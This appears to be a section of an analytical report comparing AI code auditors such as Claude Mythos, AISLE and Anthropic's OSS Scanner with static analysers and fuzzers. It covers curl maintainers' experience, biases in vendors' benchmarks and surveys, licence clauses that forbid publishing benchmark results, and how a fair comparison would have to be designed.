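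In the comments on LWN's article, readers asked how many reports Mozilla had rejected to arrive at the 271, and complained that the announcement has no proper baseline. The closest is an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The twelvefold increase could come from a better model, a much larger search or both. One of Anthropic's own tests suggests that the model explains part of it. With one run on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. Neither comparison includes a static analyser or a fuzzer.

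Google's figure of 1,072 fixes for Chrome covers AI-assisted work in general, including fixes for flaws that AI did not discover, so it can't be compared with Mozilla's 271. The side-by-side record of Big Sleep and Fuzzilli in V8 is more useful than either figure for judging AI against older tools.

Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, at most one raw finding in 20 became a report. The rest weren't necessarily false, since some may have been duplicates or too trivial to pass on. A company could describe the same search as producing thousands of findings or 99.

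Checking findings before reporting them may also make fixes more likely. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI-assisted search and verifies each finding before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, compared with 12% of Anthropic's 5,087. The small project has dealt with far fewer maintainers, and the flaws may differ in kind, so checking can't explain the whole difference.

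### curl's experience

The curl project provides the best evidence from maintainers who receive AI findings, because its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published the results of a series of AI scans. curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its developers had run static analysers constantly and fuzzed the code for years before the first scan.

| Date | AI auditor | Reported as vulnerabilities | Outcome |
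|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 to 10 months before May 2026 | AISLE, ZeroPath, Codex Security | Not published | 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably a dozen or more CVEs |
| 6 May 2026 | Claude Mythos | 5 | 1 confirmed, low severity |
| 24 August 2026 | Claude Mythos, ZeroPath, Codex Security | 0 | |
| Late August 2026 | AISLE | 29 | 6 CVEs |
| 5 November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 confirmed, low severity |

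Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded from the May scan that AI analysers are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. They can detect when a comment doesn't match the code beneath it, check code for platforms on which the project can't run its other analysers, and compare the code with the internet protocols it implements. But he saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, and he called the excitement about it "primarily marketing".

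The first conclusion has strong support. Analysers and fuzzers had checked the same code for years, and AI tools then led to 200 to 300 further fixes. This is one expert's judgement of one codebase, but curl is a hard test because so many others have searched it. The comparison favours the AI tools somewhat, since curl's developers had already fixed whatever the older tools could find.

The second is weaker, for a similar reason. Mythos came after three other AI auditors, and Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find, so its small yield is little evidence about which tool is best. To learn whether Mythos is better than AISLE, someone would have to run both on the code as it stood before either had scanned it.

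The August scans have the reverse problem. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presents them as a victory for AISLE, which published the article. But curl's developers had already dealt with the flaws from Mythos's earlier scan, so any that remained were ones Mythos had missed. The scans are better evidence that code can still have flaws when an auditor finds none. AISLE's six CVEs came within days of three AI auditors finding nothing, and Anthropic's scanner found five more vulnerabilities in November, though some of those may be in new code, and Anthropic may have changed the model or the harness in the meantime.

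The November scan also shows how much depends on the definition of a flaw. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced in October, sends its findings straight to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as an optional fast track that skips human review. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as follows:

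| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The finding in the last row described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner's precision was 91% if any real bug counts as a success, close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's outside firms found, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. VulnCheck cites an earlier, partial tally from curl as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate, but both can be right, because the firms count a bug as real even when it falls outside what a project tries to defend against, while curl's maintainers were deciding whether each bug fell outside it. The maintainers had also recently raised their threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the same reports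 would have scored somewhat higher a year ago.

Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they use the label "vulnerability" much too readily. Most describe problems that no user had run into. Of these reports, 80% turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received from all sources earlier in 2026.

According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), the invented reports that AI tools used to produce have practically disappeared since spring 2026. All of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the months before October involved AI to some extent, which makes it hard to count human researchers' reports separately and use that count as a baseline.

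The volume of reports has itself become a burden. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (*curl up 2026 summary*). In October the project began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that volunteers could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the number of reports and describes the key maintainers as overloaded. An AI auditor that finds more real bugs can therefore leave a project worse off for a while if nobody has time to fix them.

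### Flaws that survived for decades

Anthropic's best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. Carlini and colleagues also describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg. It appears only when a single video frame has more than 65,000 separate parts, whereas ordinary video uses a handful. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, more than five million automated tests had failed to detect it.

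These cases show that an AI auditor can find flaws that people and other tools had missed, and the FFmpeg flaw suggests why. A fuzzer that mutates ordinary videos will rarely produce such a frame, but a model can infer from the code that a counter will eventually reach a reserved value. The compiler flaw that AFuzz found in V8 follows the same pattern.

The age of a flaw is weaker evidence of a tool's ability than it seems. Any flaw first found in 27-year-old code has survived 27 years of searching, whichever tool finds it. Fuzzing had a similar success with the old OpenSSL flaw, which it found after a language model wrote a new fuzz target. In a paired comparison, an old flaw that only the AI auditor found counts as one discordant flaw in its favour. Judging which tool is better also requires the flaws that the other tools found and the AI auditor missed, and nobody publishes articles about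 those.

The OpenBSD search illustrates how much a successful tool might miss. Its thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total, found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of finding it, a second search of the same size would miss it with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The real chance could be higher or lower, since Anthropic directed different runs at different files and did not report repeating the search.

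No one spent $20,000 looking for the same flaws with older tools. At the price Fleischer and colleagues paid in their test of Jazzer, $20,000 would buy more than 40 years of processor time, though extra processor time alone would probably achieve little, as it did in that test. But the money could also pay an expert to write fuzz targets for neglected code or rules for a static analyser, and both have uncovered flaws that the standard set-up missed. The OpenBSD result therefore doesn't show what the older tools could have found with equal effort.

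A new kind of tool's first scan also finds a backlog of old flaws. Suppose a program has accumulated 300 flaws that the tool can detect, and its developers add five more each month. The first scan could find 300 flaws, and each later monthly scan about five. A static analyser that cleared its own backlog years ago might also find five a month. In the month of the first scan, the new tool would appear 60 times better, although both detect new flaws at the same rate.

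Some of what AI auditors found in 2025 and 2026 is surely backlog of this kind. In curl, the first three AI tools led to hundreds of fixes, and the Mythos scan that followed reported only about 20 bugs. But the backlog hasn't run out as quickly as the simple argument predicts. Firefox had more fixes from the second search than from the first, and 41 of the 45 reports that curl received in November described real problems, after at least five AI scans. Newer models and different harnesses seem to find flaws that earlier ones couldn't detect. We don't yet know how many flaws an AI auditor would find each month in a project that has used one for years. That number matters more than the first total to a team deciding whether to replace an analyser.

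### How many AI-found flaws attackers use

VulnCheck tracks which vulnerabilities attackers have exploited. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI (1.3%), roughly the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. By 9 November, they had exploited 2 of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic (0.45%).

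The lower rate for Anthropic is weak evidence that its flaws matter less. If the true rate were 1.3%, we would expect about six of the 442 flaws to be exploited, and would see two or fewer by chance about 7% of the time. Many of the 442 are also recent. For flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of the year, the median time from CVE publication to listing was 80 days.

Exploitation rates are relevant to the value of finding a flaw, but they are almost useless for judging how well a tool detects flaws, because attackers choose flaws by how widely the software is used and how much they stand to gain. A tool that found every flaw in a little-used program could have an exploitation rate of zero.

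The exploitation rate is ambiguous even as a measure of value. Attackers may leave a flaw alone because it is trivial, or because maintainers fixed it and users updated before anyone could exploit it, in which case a low rate is a success. The similar rates for AI-found and other vulnerabilities are evidence against the idea that AI auditors find mostly harmless flaws, but only for flaws that received a CVE. That excludes the 36 ordinary bugs in curl and most of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates.

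## Comparisons published by companies that sell the tools

A count of discovered flaws has no baseline, but a company can add one by running older tools on the flaws its own tool has found. AISLE did this in July 2026 with HoF-Bench, a set of 95 CVEs all credited to its own systems. Vlcek, in *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, reports that Snyk Code, the best traditional scanner, found 12.1% of these flaws, while the best language model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 68%. Vlcek concludes that AI tools should become the main source of findings and that keeping an older analyser beside them mostly adds noise. Even if all the figures are accurate, they may not support that conclusion.

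### Reference sets drawn from one tool's findings

Imagine a program with 100 flaws and three tools. Each tool finds 40 of the flaws, and any two of them have 10 in common. The tools are equally good, but their recall depends on who supplied the reference set:

| Reference set | AI auditor | Static analyser | Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 flaws | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The 40 that the AI auditor found | 100% | 25% | 25% |
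| The 40 behind the analyser's correct warnings | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| The 40 behind the fuzzer's crashes | 25% | 25% | 100% |

Each tool looks four times as good as the others on its own list, even though all the flaws on these lists are real and all the scores are correct.

Earlier use of a tool makes the problem worse. Suppose the developers had run the static analyser for years and fixed the 40 flaws it reported. Those fixes removed 10 of the 40 flaws the AI auditor would have found, so it finds the other 30. If someone uses those 30 as the reference set, the analyser scores zero because the developers have already fixed everything it reported.

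AISLE's list certainly has the first bias. It probably has some of the second too, because older tools had already searched the code. But Vlcek writes that open-source projects rarely use commercial analysers. If the eight projects never ran Snyk Code, their developers can't have fixed the flaws that only it would have reported, which may be why it scored 12.1% rather than zero.

The list of flaws didn't come from GPT-5.6 luna, so the model's 68% score wasn't guaranteed. But AI auditors tend to miss the same flaws, as the models in SecPRBench did, so a list compiled with one of them favours the others too. The mix of flaws also affects the comparison, since 37 of the 95 concern login or permission checks, and the static analyser Snyk Code missed all three authorization flaws in VulnBench 2.0.

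The scoring probably helped the models as well. GPT-5.6 luna had four passes, and HoF-Bench credits only findings that explain the attack. A language model can write that explanation, while a static analyser usually gives a rule, a short description and a path. Vlcek doesn't explain how the judge treated warnings that identified the right flaw without describing an attack.

Even the 12.1% is hard to interpret, because finding 11 of the 95 flaws would give 11.6% and finding 12 would give 12.6%. It could be an average of 11.5 flaws over two runs, 11 flaws plus half credit for another, or 11 flaws from a shorter list of 91. The HoF-Bench paper doesn't resolve this because it includes no static analysers.

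AISLE's list can include only flaws that AISLE found. Snyk Code also found 11 or 12 of them but not the other 83 or 84, which is good evidence that AISLE finds many flaws Snyk Code would miss. Whether a team can safely drop its analyser depends on the flaws that only the analyser finds, and the list can't include those. In VulnBench 2.0, Snyk Code found 16 flaws that Opus 5 missed.

Vlcek's figure for the encryption library OpenSSL is better evidence. AISLE found 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws disclosed in three consecutive security releases, and other people could have reported more than the remaining three. But AISLE's share of disclosed flaws still depends on how hard each party searched.

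Vlcek also puts AISLE's "effective false positive rate" below 5%, but he doesn't define the rate or give a sample. Only 6 of AISLE's 29 reports to curl in August became CVEs, so the rate may count all real bugs as correct findings, even those that aren't security flaws.

Vlcek cites Lipp and colleagues as showing that commercial analysers miss 47% to 80% of real CVEs. But only one of their six tools was commercial, and even that tool's lowest detection rate, 20%, is well above the 12.1% on AISLE's list. Lipp and colleagues' list of 192 flaws did not come from a single tool, although 111 came from Magma, a benchmark designed for testing fuzzers.

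Snyk has published a comparison with the opposite bias. VulnBench JS 1.0 used Snyk Code's own findings as the reference set. The best language model had an F-score of 75.4%, which Snyk described as 24.6 points behind the static analyser. *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark* (Johnson, 2026) lists using the seller's own score as the reference value among the warning signs in sellers' charts. Snyk did label the score as relative to its own findings, and Tal and colleagues dropped that reference set for VulnBench 2.0.

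### DeepSource's ranking

DeepSource sells an AI code reviewer. DeepSource's *Benchmarks* ranks the product first of eight on the OpenSSF CVE Benchmark, a public collection of past flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. DeepSource describes the test as 165 real-life vulnerabilities, but the 165 entries are 82 vulnerable versions of the code and 83 repaired ones. The published percentages imply these counts:

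| Tool | Flaws found (of 82) | Repaired flaws still reported (of 83) | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSource | 60 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Cursor Bugbot | 72 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Devin Review | 57 | 7 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI Codex | 54 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Greptile | 47 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Claude Code | 39 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Semgrep (free edition) | 20 | 7 | 0.37 |
| CodeRabbit | 18 | 0 | 0.36 |

Bugbot found 12 more flaws than DeepSource, but DeepSource leads because the ranking uses F1, the ordinary F-score, which gives precision the same weight as recall. Under F3, which gives recall much more weight, Bugbot would come first with 0.86 and DeepSource second with 0.75. Pellew and Raza chose F3 for the ranking that their own product leads. Each company has a reasonable argument for its measure, and each company's product ranks first under the measure it chose.

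In DeepSource's comparison, a tool that reported the listed flaw in every entry, repaired or not, would get an F1 score of 0.66, higher than Claude Code's. This undercuts DeepSource's reason for using F1, which is that a tool can't get a high score by reporting too much or too little.

The 100% precision that DeepSource advertises reflects only one kind of false alarm. On repaired code, a tool loses credit only if it reports the same flaw the developers had fixed. Other false alarms are not counted, and a tool that posts 15 comments on an entry gets the same credit as one that posts a single correct comment. Bugbot did make 25 errors of this kind and DeepSource made none, but DeepSource's customers could still see false alarms.

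DeepSource also describes three flaws that no other tool found, including a redirect that an attacker can point at another site. DeepSource and Bugbot therefore have at most 57 flaws in common, so Bugbot must have found at least 15 that DeepSource missed, and DeepSource describes none of them.

The comparison with static analysis is weak. Semgrep's free edition is the only static analyser in the ranking, and it scanned each vulnerable file separately with automatically chosen rules, while DeepSource's product received the whole repository. According to OpenSSF, the benchmark comes with ready-made connections for three other tools, CodeQL, ESLint and nodejsscan, but DeepSource reports no results for them. Running them was feasible, since *Comparing ML-Based Predictions and Static Analyzer Tools for Vulnerability Detection*, an academic study, had already tested all three on the same benchmark.

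Claude Code was also at a disadvantage. Its instructions were to ignore denial-of-service problems and any finding it was less than 70% confident in, so any denial-of-service flaws among the 82 would count as misses. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which is several versions old as of December 2026.

The AI tools in the test may all have been trained on some of the flaws and their fixes. The CVE numbers of the three flaws that DeepSource describes date from 2017 and 2019, long before any of these models. The benchmark also publishes the code from before and after each fix, with a note on the weakness. A model that has memorised a fix could score better both by identifying the flaw in the old code and by not flagging the new code. DeepSource also narrowed the search by presenting the vulnerable files as newly added and leaving out any longer than 1,000 lines.

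The judge for this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5, did not see which tool had produced each finding. DeepSource has published all the judged results, so anyone can recompute the ranking under another measure. Its other ranking, for detecting passwords and keys left in code, uses a private dataset of 518 secrets, so outsiders can't check DeepSource's report that it found 453 of them with 6 false alarms.

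### Claims that older tools can't find whole kinds of flaw

The full title of Vlcek's article adds that "Your SAST Was Never Even Looking" for the flaws attackers now find, but by AISLE's own figures, Snyk Code found about one in eight of them. VentureBeat makes a broader claim in a table of seven "vulnerability classes" that lists why current methods miss each one. It says the old flaws in operating systems went undetected because "SAST lacks semantic reasoning" and fuzzers miss logic flaws.

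The evidence in VentureBeat's table is Anthropic's list of successes, such as the old OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws. Several of the classes of flaw rest on one or two examples, and nobody ran a static analyser and Claude Mythos on the same sample from any class. A tool that missed one flaw may still find most others of the same kind.

The claim about semantic reasoning is also partly a confusion of terms. Lipp and colleagues divide analysers into syntactic ones, such as Flawfinder, which look for suspicious patterns in the code's text, and semantic ones, such as CodeQL and Infer, which follow how data and control move through the program. The claim is much more plausible for logic bugs and permission checks.

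Vlcek concedes that AI tools also have weak spots, such as absolute path traversal, but says that many of the same classes of flaw are almost absent from the older tools' results. Snyk Code, however, found all 16 path traversals in VulnBench 2.0. Snyk's staff wrote the benchmark's list of flaws, and it covers path traversal in general, not just the absolute kind, but the result still suggests that the tool checks for such flaws.

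### Surveys of practitioners' trust

Some sellers report what security staff think of AI tools. The most widely reported result of 2026 is a fall from 29% to 9% in a survey by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration testing, in which testers attack a running system with its owner's permission. Four publications describe the same fall in four ways:

- Cobalt's *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026) presents it as a 20-point drop in full automation as a preferred approach.
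- In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*, the article's text gives it as the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI automation.
- In OODA Loop's *AI Decline?*, it is the share of professionals who thought fully autonomous AI could meet their company's testing needs.
- Fadilpašić (2026), in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*, turned it into a figure for trust.

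Someone who prefers to combine AI with human testers, as 47% of the respondents do, may trust the AI tools a good deal.

A second figure changed in the same way. Cobalt reports that 78% of security teams have experienced false negatives (missed flaws) from automated tools, which could include ordinary scanners. In Infosecurity Magazine's version, 78% said that fully automated scanning tools had missed critical vulnerabilities, and TechRadar's headline called them AI tools. Every tool misses flaws, so the figure mostly measures how many teams have noticed. Cobalt's business also depends on demand for human testers. The survey covers testing of running systems, so it has little bearing on AI auditors that read source code.

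Other sellers' surveys have similar limitations. *AI pentesting in 2026* reports on a Pentest-Tools.com survey of 158 practitioners, who all already used AI-assisted tools. ProjectDiscovery's *The Trust Gap Behind the AI Coding Boom* covers about 200 practitioners, who want tools that show their work and stay within set limits. ProjectDiscovery concludes that the market mostly doesn't offer this yet.

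An academic survey of 60 practitioners in 27 countries, *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found more favourable views. In it, 69% of users were satisfied with their AI tools, though many worried about false alarms and missing context. With at most 60 users, the margin of error is at least about 12 points. None of these surveys measured detection, and practitioners can't know how many flaws a tool missed unless someone finds them later.

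### Licences that forbid publishing results

Independent researchers could correct sellers' figures, but some licences forbid them to publish their results. The *Terms of Service* of Checkmarx, which sells static analysis tools, bar users from competitive benchmarking and from giving third parties any output of the product, "including but not limited to benchmarking results". The same agreement lets Checkmarx publish anonymised benchmarking insights from its customers' use.

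In a 2021 statement to the US government, *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, Miller and Heymann quote similar terms from the licences of three commercial analysers. Two forbid comparisons with other products, and the third requires the company's written approval before anyone discloses test results. Such terms are called DeWitt clauses and date from 1983, when Oracle added one to its licence after researchers compared seven database systems, including Oracle's.

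In 2009, Miller and a colleague published a comparison of two leading analysers, Fortify and Coverity, with a skilled human analyst. The tools found only a small share of the serious flaws the analyst found. Both companies later adopted licences that prohibit publishing such results, and one of them demanded that the university withdraw the paper, but the university refused.

These terms make the public evidence incomplete and probably biased in favour of AI tools. Researchers often test free analysers instead of commercial ones. Lipp and colleagues tested one commercial tool, withholding its name to protect the company, and it did better than all the free ones. If commercial analysers are generally better than free ones, comparisons that use only free ones will overstate what AI adds. A company that requires written approval could also allow flattering results and block the rest.

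AISLE and Kolega.Dev have both published scores for Snyk Code despite these clauses. GitHub's (2020) terms for CodeQL allow academic research and don't ban publishing results, which may be one reason so many academic tests include CodeQL.

### Why sellers' results still count

Some figures from sellers are worth using, because sellers know their products, can pay for large tests and often hold the best data. AISLE's public list of AI-found CVEs is useful for studying what such tools detect, and VulnBench 2.0, a seller's study, makes its runs and scorer public.

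The main fault in AISLE's comparison is where its reference set came from, which would be a problem whoever had published it. Yohn and colleagues, who weren't selling any of the tools, had the same problem because they used Bandit's findings as their answer key. A disclosed interest is a reason to check a result, but it isn't enough to reject the result without a specific fault.

Johnson, who works for the code-security company Endor Labs, argues that even a biased benchmark is informative because it usually begins as a measure the development team uses, so it shows what the company is trying to improve. However, a product tuned against a benchmark will score better there than elsewhere. Kolega.Dev's product had a recall of 80.9% in the RealVuln paper. Hasan later reported in *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* that Kolega Enterprise had a recall of 95% on the same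 26 applications, against 58% for the best general model. The product may have improved, but its makers also compiled the list of flaws used for scoring. Hasan discloses this and invites readers to rerun the test. The "real vulnerabilities" in the title are flaws that people planted in teaching and competition software.

Endor Labs compared its own AI product with four traditional analysers (Semgrep's open-source edition, OpenGrep, Bearer and CodeQL) and two general models. It reports that the product detected 64 of the 106 types of weakness in the test, while the next best tool detected 36. Its researchers pooled the findings of all the tools and added flaws they had found by hand. The tools all missed the same 43% of this list, so no tool's recall could exceed 57%. Pooling is fairer than building the list from one tool's findings, but it still leaves out any flaw that both the tools and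 the researchers missed. Johnson admits that the two general models beat the company's product on some measures, that the product's F-score was only 0.465, and that the company published averages without the spread between runs.

### Questions to ask about a seller's figure

- Who found the flaws in the reference set? If one of the tested tools did, or a tool much like it, its recall on that set means little.
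- Which tools had already scanned the code, and did the developers fix what they reported?
- How many flaws does the percentage stand for? A percentage that doesn't match a whole number of flaws needs an explanation, and so does a benchmark that counts repaired code as flaws.
- Which edition of the older tool ran, with which rules, and on how much of the code? The settings should match what a competent customer would use.
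- What counts as a finding? Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026) shows that in one tool it is a static warning that a model has checked, and in another a crash that the tool can reproduce. Totals from two such tools aren't comparable.
- What counts as a false alarm? Some tests penalise only one particular wrong answer.
- Were the flaws public before the models' training data ended?
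- Does the order change under another reasonable measure, such as F3 in place of F1?
- How much did the results vary between runs? Johnson distrusts any tool that uses a language model and reports no variation at all.
- Which flaws did the seller's own tool miss? Johnson is also suspicious of a product that wins every category, because finding more flaws usually means more false alarms.
- Can outsiders get the raw output, including that of the competing tools?
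- If the figure comes from a survey, what was the exact wording of the question?

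## What a decisive comparison would have to include

No published comparison would pass all of those checks. Part of the difficulty is that "Do AI auditors do better than the older tools?" is really several questions, and they need different studies:

| Question | What to count | Study that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI auditor find more real flaws? | Discordant flaws | Paired benchmark of known flaws |
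| Does it raise fewer false alarms per real flaw? | All findings, checked by people | Both tools on the current code of ordinary projects |
| Does it cost less per real flaw? | Tool costs and staff hours | Either of the above, with full cost records |
| Does it find different kinds of flaw? | Discordant flaws in each class | Paired benchmark with many flaws per class |
| Does it leave fewer flaws for attackers? | Flaws that other people find later | Trial on new code in production |

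A tool can win on one count and lose on another, as Opus 5 and Snyk Code did in VulnBench 2.0.

Benchmarks dense with flaws give a poor estimate of how often a tool raises false alarms, so researchers would have to run both kinds of tool on current code and check every finding by hand. If there are too many to check, they should check a random sample, not the findings that look most serious.

Cost per real flaw depends mostly on staff time. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs 15 minutes per finding. Checking Opus 5's 114 findings in VulnBench 2.0 would cost $1,710, about ten times the model's $165 bill, for a total of $22 per real flaw. Checking Snyk Code's 425 findings would cost $6,375, or $72 per real flaw, plus the licence. In the classes of flaw that the benchmark scores, the cost per real flaw would be $20 for Opus 5 and $22 for Snyk Code. A study that reports only the model's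 bill therefore omits most of the cost. Studies should also time the reviewers, since a well-explained finding may take less time to check than a bare warning.

### Lessons from fuzzing research

Fuzzing researchers have had similar problems. A fuzzer's results depend on chance, and the people who build a new fuzzer usually design the test that shows it beating older ones. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues found that 17 of 32 fuzzing papers didn't report the number of runs. They recommended comparing fuzzers against a sensible baseline on programs with known bugs, repeating 24-hour runs many times (they used 30) and applying a statistical test to the results. They also recommended counting bugs rather than crashes, since one bug can cause many crashes.

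Researchers were slow to follow this advice. None of the later evaluations listed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) used 30 runs. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 63% used no statistical test, 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, and a fifth left out a relevant leading competitor. Eight papers gave one fuzzer more computing resources than another, and in four of those the new fuzzer got preparation time that didn't count towards its total.

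With too few runs, even a suitable statistical test can miss a large difference. Schloegel and colleagues give an example in which one fuzzer scores 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 for code coverage in three runs, and another scores 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second is clearly better, but the usual test, Mann-Whitney, uses only the order of the six results. Three of the six ranks can be assigned to the first fuzzer in 20 ways, and two of these separate the fuzzers completely. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Twenty-two of the 150 papers used this test with five runs or fewer.

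Discovery counts also turned out to be unreliable. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs that 35 papers had claimed, and could confirm only 43% as valid and either fixed or acknowledged by developers. Maintainers had ignored another 20%, and 11% were invalid. Most of the rest were still confidential. Six CVEs claimed for the fuzzer MemLock referred to a single bug. MemLock had also reported many more "unique crashes" than the older fuzzer AFL in its developers' tests, but when Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes, AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three.

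Li et al., Yang et al. and Tal et al. each ran every AI configuration only once in their main tests, which puts research on AI auditors roughly where fuzzing research was in 2018. Guidelines alone probably won't fix this, since they didn't fix it for fuzzing.

### Choosing the flaws

Each vulnerable program in the benchmark should come with a repaired version, as in SecPRBench, because otherwise a tool can score well by flagging everything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used such pairs in its Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE), a series of tests of static analysers. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes the sixth. NIST calculated a "discrimination rate", which credits a tool only if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the repaired one. One analyser, which NIST calls Tool D, found 13 of 75 flaws in the network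 program Wireshark but still reported six of the 13 after the repair.

The flawed and repaired versions should also look alike. NIST created some of its SQL injection flaws by replacing a safe database function with an unsafe one, so a tool could tell the versions apart by the function's name. Delaitre and colleagues concluded that the repaired code should have kept the unsafe function and filtered its input. That would have tested whether a tool can recognise that the filtering makes the input safe.

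The test should use only flaws that became public after every model's training data ended, so that the data can't include public reports of them. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6, whose training data extends to June 2026, that means July 2026 or later. For the same reason, the static analysers should be versions released before the earliest disclosure.

Planting new flaws also avoids the training problem, and DARPA's organisers mostly did that for the AI Cyber Challenge. But planted flaws can change which tool looks best. In Wireshark, the analysers that found anything detected an average of 29% of the flaws NIST planted and 9% of the real ones. Tool F found the most planted flaws, 42%, but only 2% of the real ones. Tool C found 31% of the planted flaws and 18% of the real ones.

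Real, recent flaws are therefore the better choice, but once the organisers publish them, later models may train on them. The organisers would have to keep part of the list secret or add new flaws every few months.

The reference set should also pool flaws found by static analysers, fuzzers, AI auditors and human reviewers, because a list drawn from one tool favours that tool. People would check the findings of every tool in the test and add the real ones to the list. Tal and colleagues did part of this, but only for findings that Snyk Code had not reported. To estimate how much the pooled list still favours its contributors, the organisers can remove the flaws that only one tool contributed, rescore that tool and see how far its recall falls. The list would probably understate the recall of a tool that had no part in building it by a similar amount.

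The organisers should also choose the mix of flaw classes before running any tool, because choosing it afterwards could determine which tool wins. A reasonable starting point is the mix among recently disclosed flaws in the same kind of software.

### Scoring and repeated runs

A finding should count only if it identifies the root cause. NIST's analysts graded each warning on a five-level scale, from a miss, through a hint that might lead a reviewer to the flaw, to a full match that gave the whole path to it. Tools E and F each found 12 of the Wireshark flaws under NIST's ordinary rule, which also accepts partial matches. Nine of Tool E's 12 were full matches, but only one of Tool F's was.

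The rule has to be fair to tools that don't write explanations. For an injection flaw, a static analyser's report of the correct path from source to sink is enough explanation. A fuzzer reports an input that makes the program fail, so the judges can apply the repair and check whether the failure disappears. The judges also shouldn't know which tool produced a finding. This is hard when one tool writes paragraphs and another gives line numbers, but converting all the output to a common format, as NIST did, would help. If the judge is a language model, people should check a random sample of its decisions.

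Each AI auditor and fuzzer should run at least ten times. Schloegel and colleagues recommend this minimum for fuzzers, and the AI auditors in HoF-Bench varied enough between passes to need something similar. Researchers should report the average result of a single run and the combined result of all the runs, with the false alarms and costs of each. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) recommends reporting several statistics, such as the mean, the median and the p-value, because no single one is perfect.

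A static analyser that gives identical output each time needs only one run.

Repeating runs doesn't make up for a short list of flaws. Ten runs on the same 100 flaws measure a tool's performance on those flaws more precisely than one run would, but they provide little evidence about how it would do on others.

### Setting up the tools

Every tool should have the same stated budget, and the budget should include preparation. In the AI Cyber Challenge, each finalist had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Reporting how many flaws each tool has found after $100, $1,000 and $10,000 would be even more useful, because the tools' ranking may change. In the Gondar study, for example, Jazzer looked expensive only at the larger of the two budgets.

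Even with equal budgets, a test may measure how reliably tools run rather than how well they find flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the challenge's final scores to reliability. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Reliability matters to customers, but researchers should report a crash separately from a missed flaw. The same applies to CodeQL's failure to finish on Binutils, which Lipp and colleagues scored as zero.

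People who know the older tools should configure them, since CodeQL found far more memory leaks once Li and colleagues had given it information about each project's own functions. NIST let most toolmakers run their own products, but even those toolmakers may not have had time to adapt them to programs with custom memory functions. A fair test would give the specialists for every tool, AI or not, the same number of hours to prepare on other code from the same projects. They would have to freeze their settings before the organisers revealed the test code, so that they couldn't tune the tools to it.

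The organisers also have to decide who writes the fuzz targets. DARPA left five projects out of its contest's scoring because they had no fuzz targets. That was sensible for a contest in which most systems depended on fuzzing, but it hides one of fuzzing's main weaknesses, its need for those targets. A test for ordinary software teams should include projects without targets and count the time it takes to write them.

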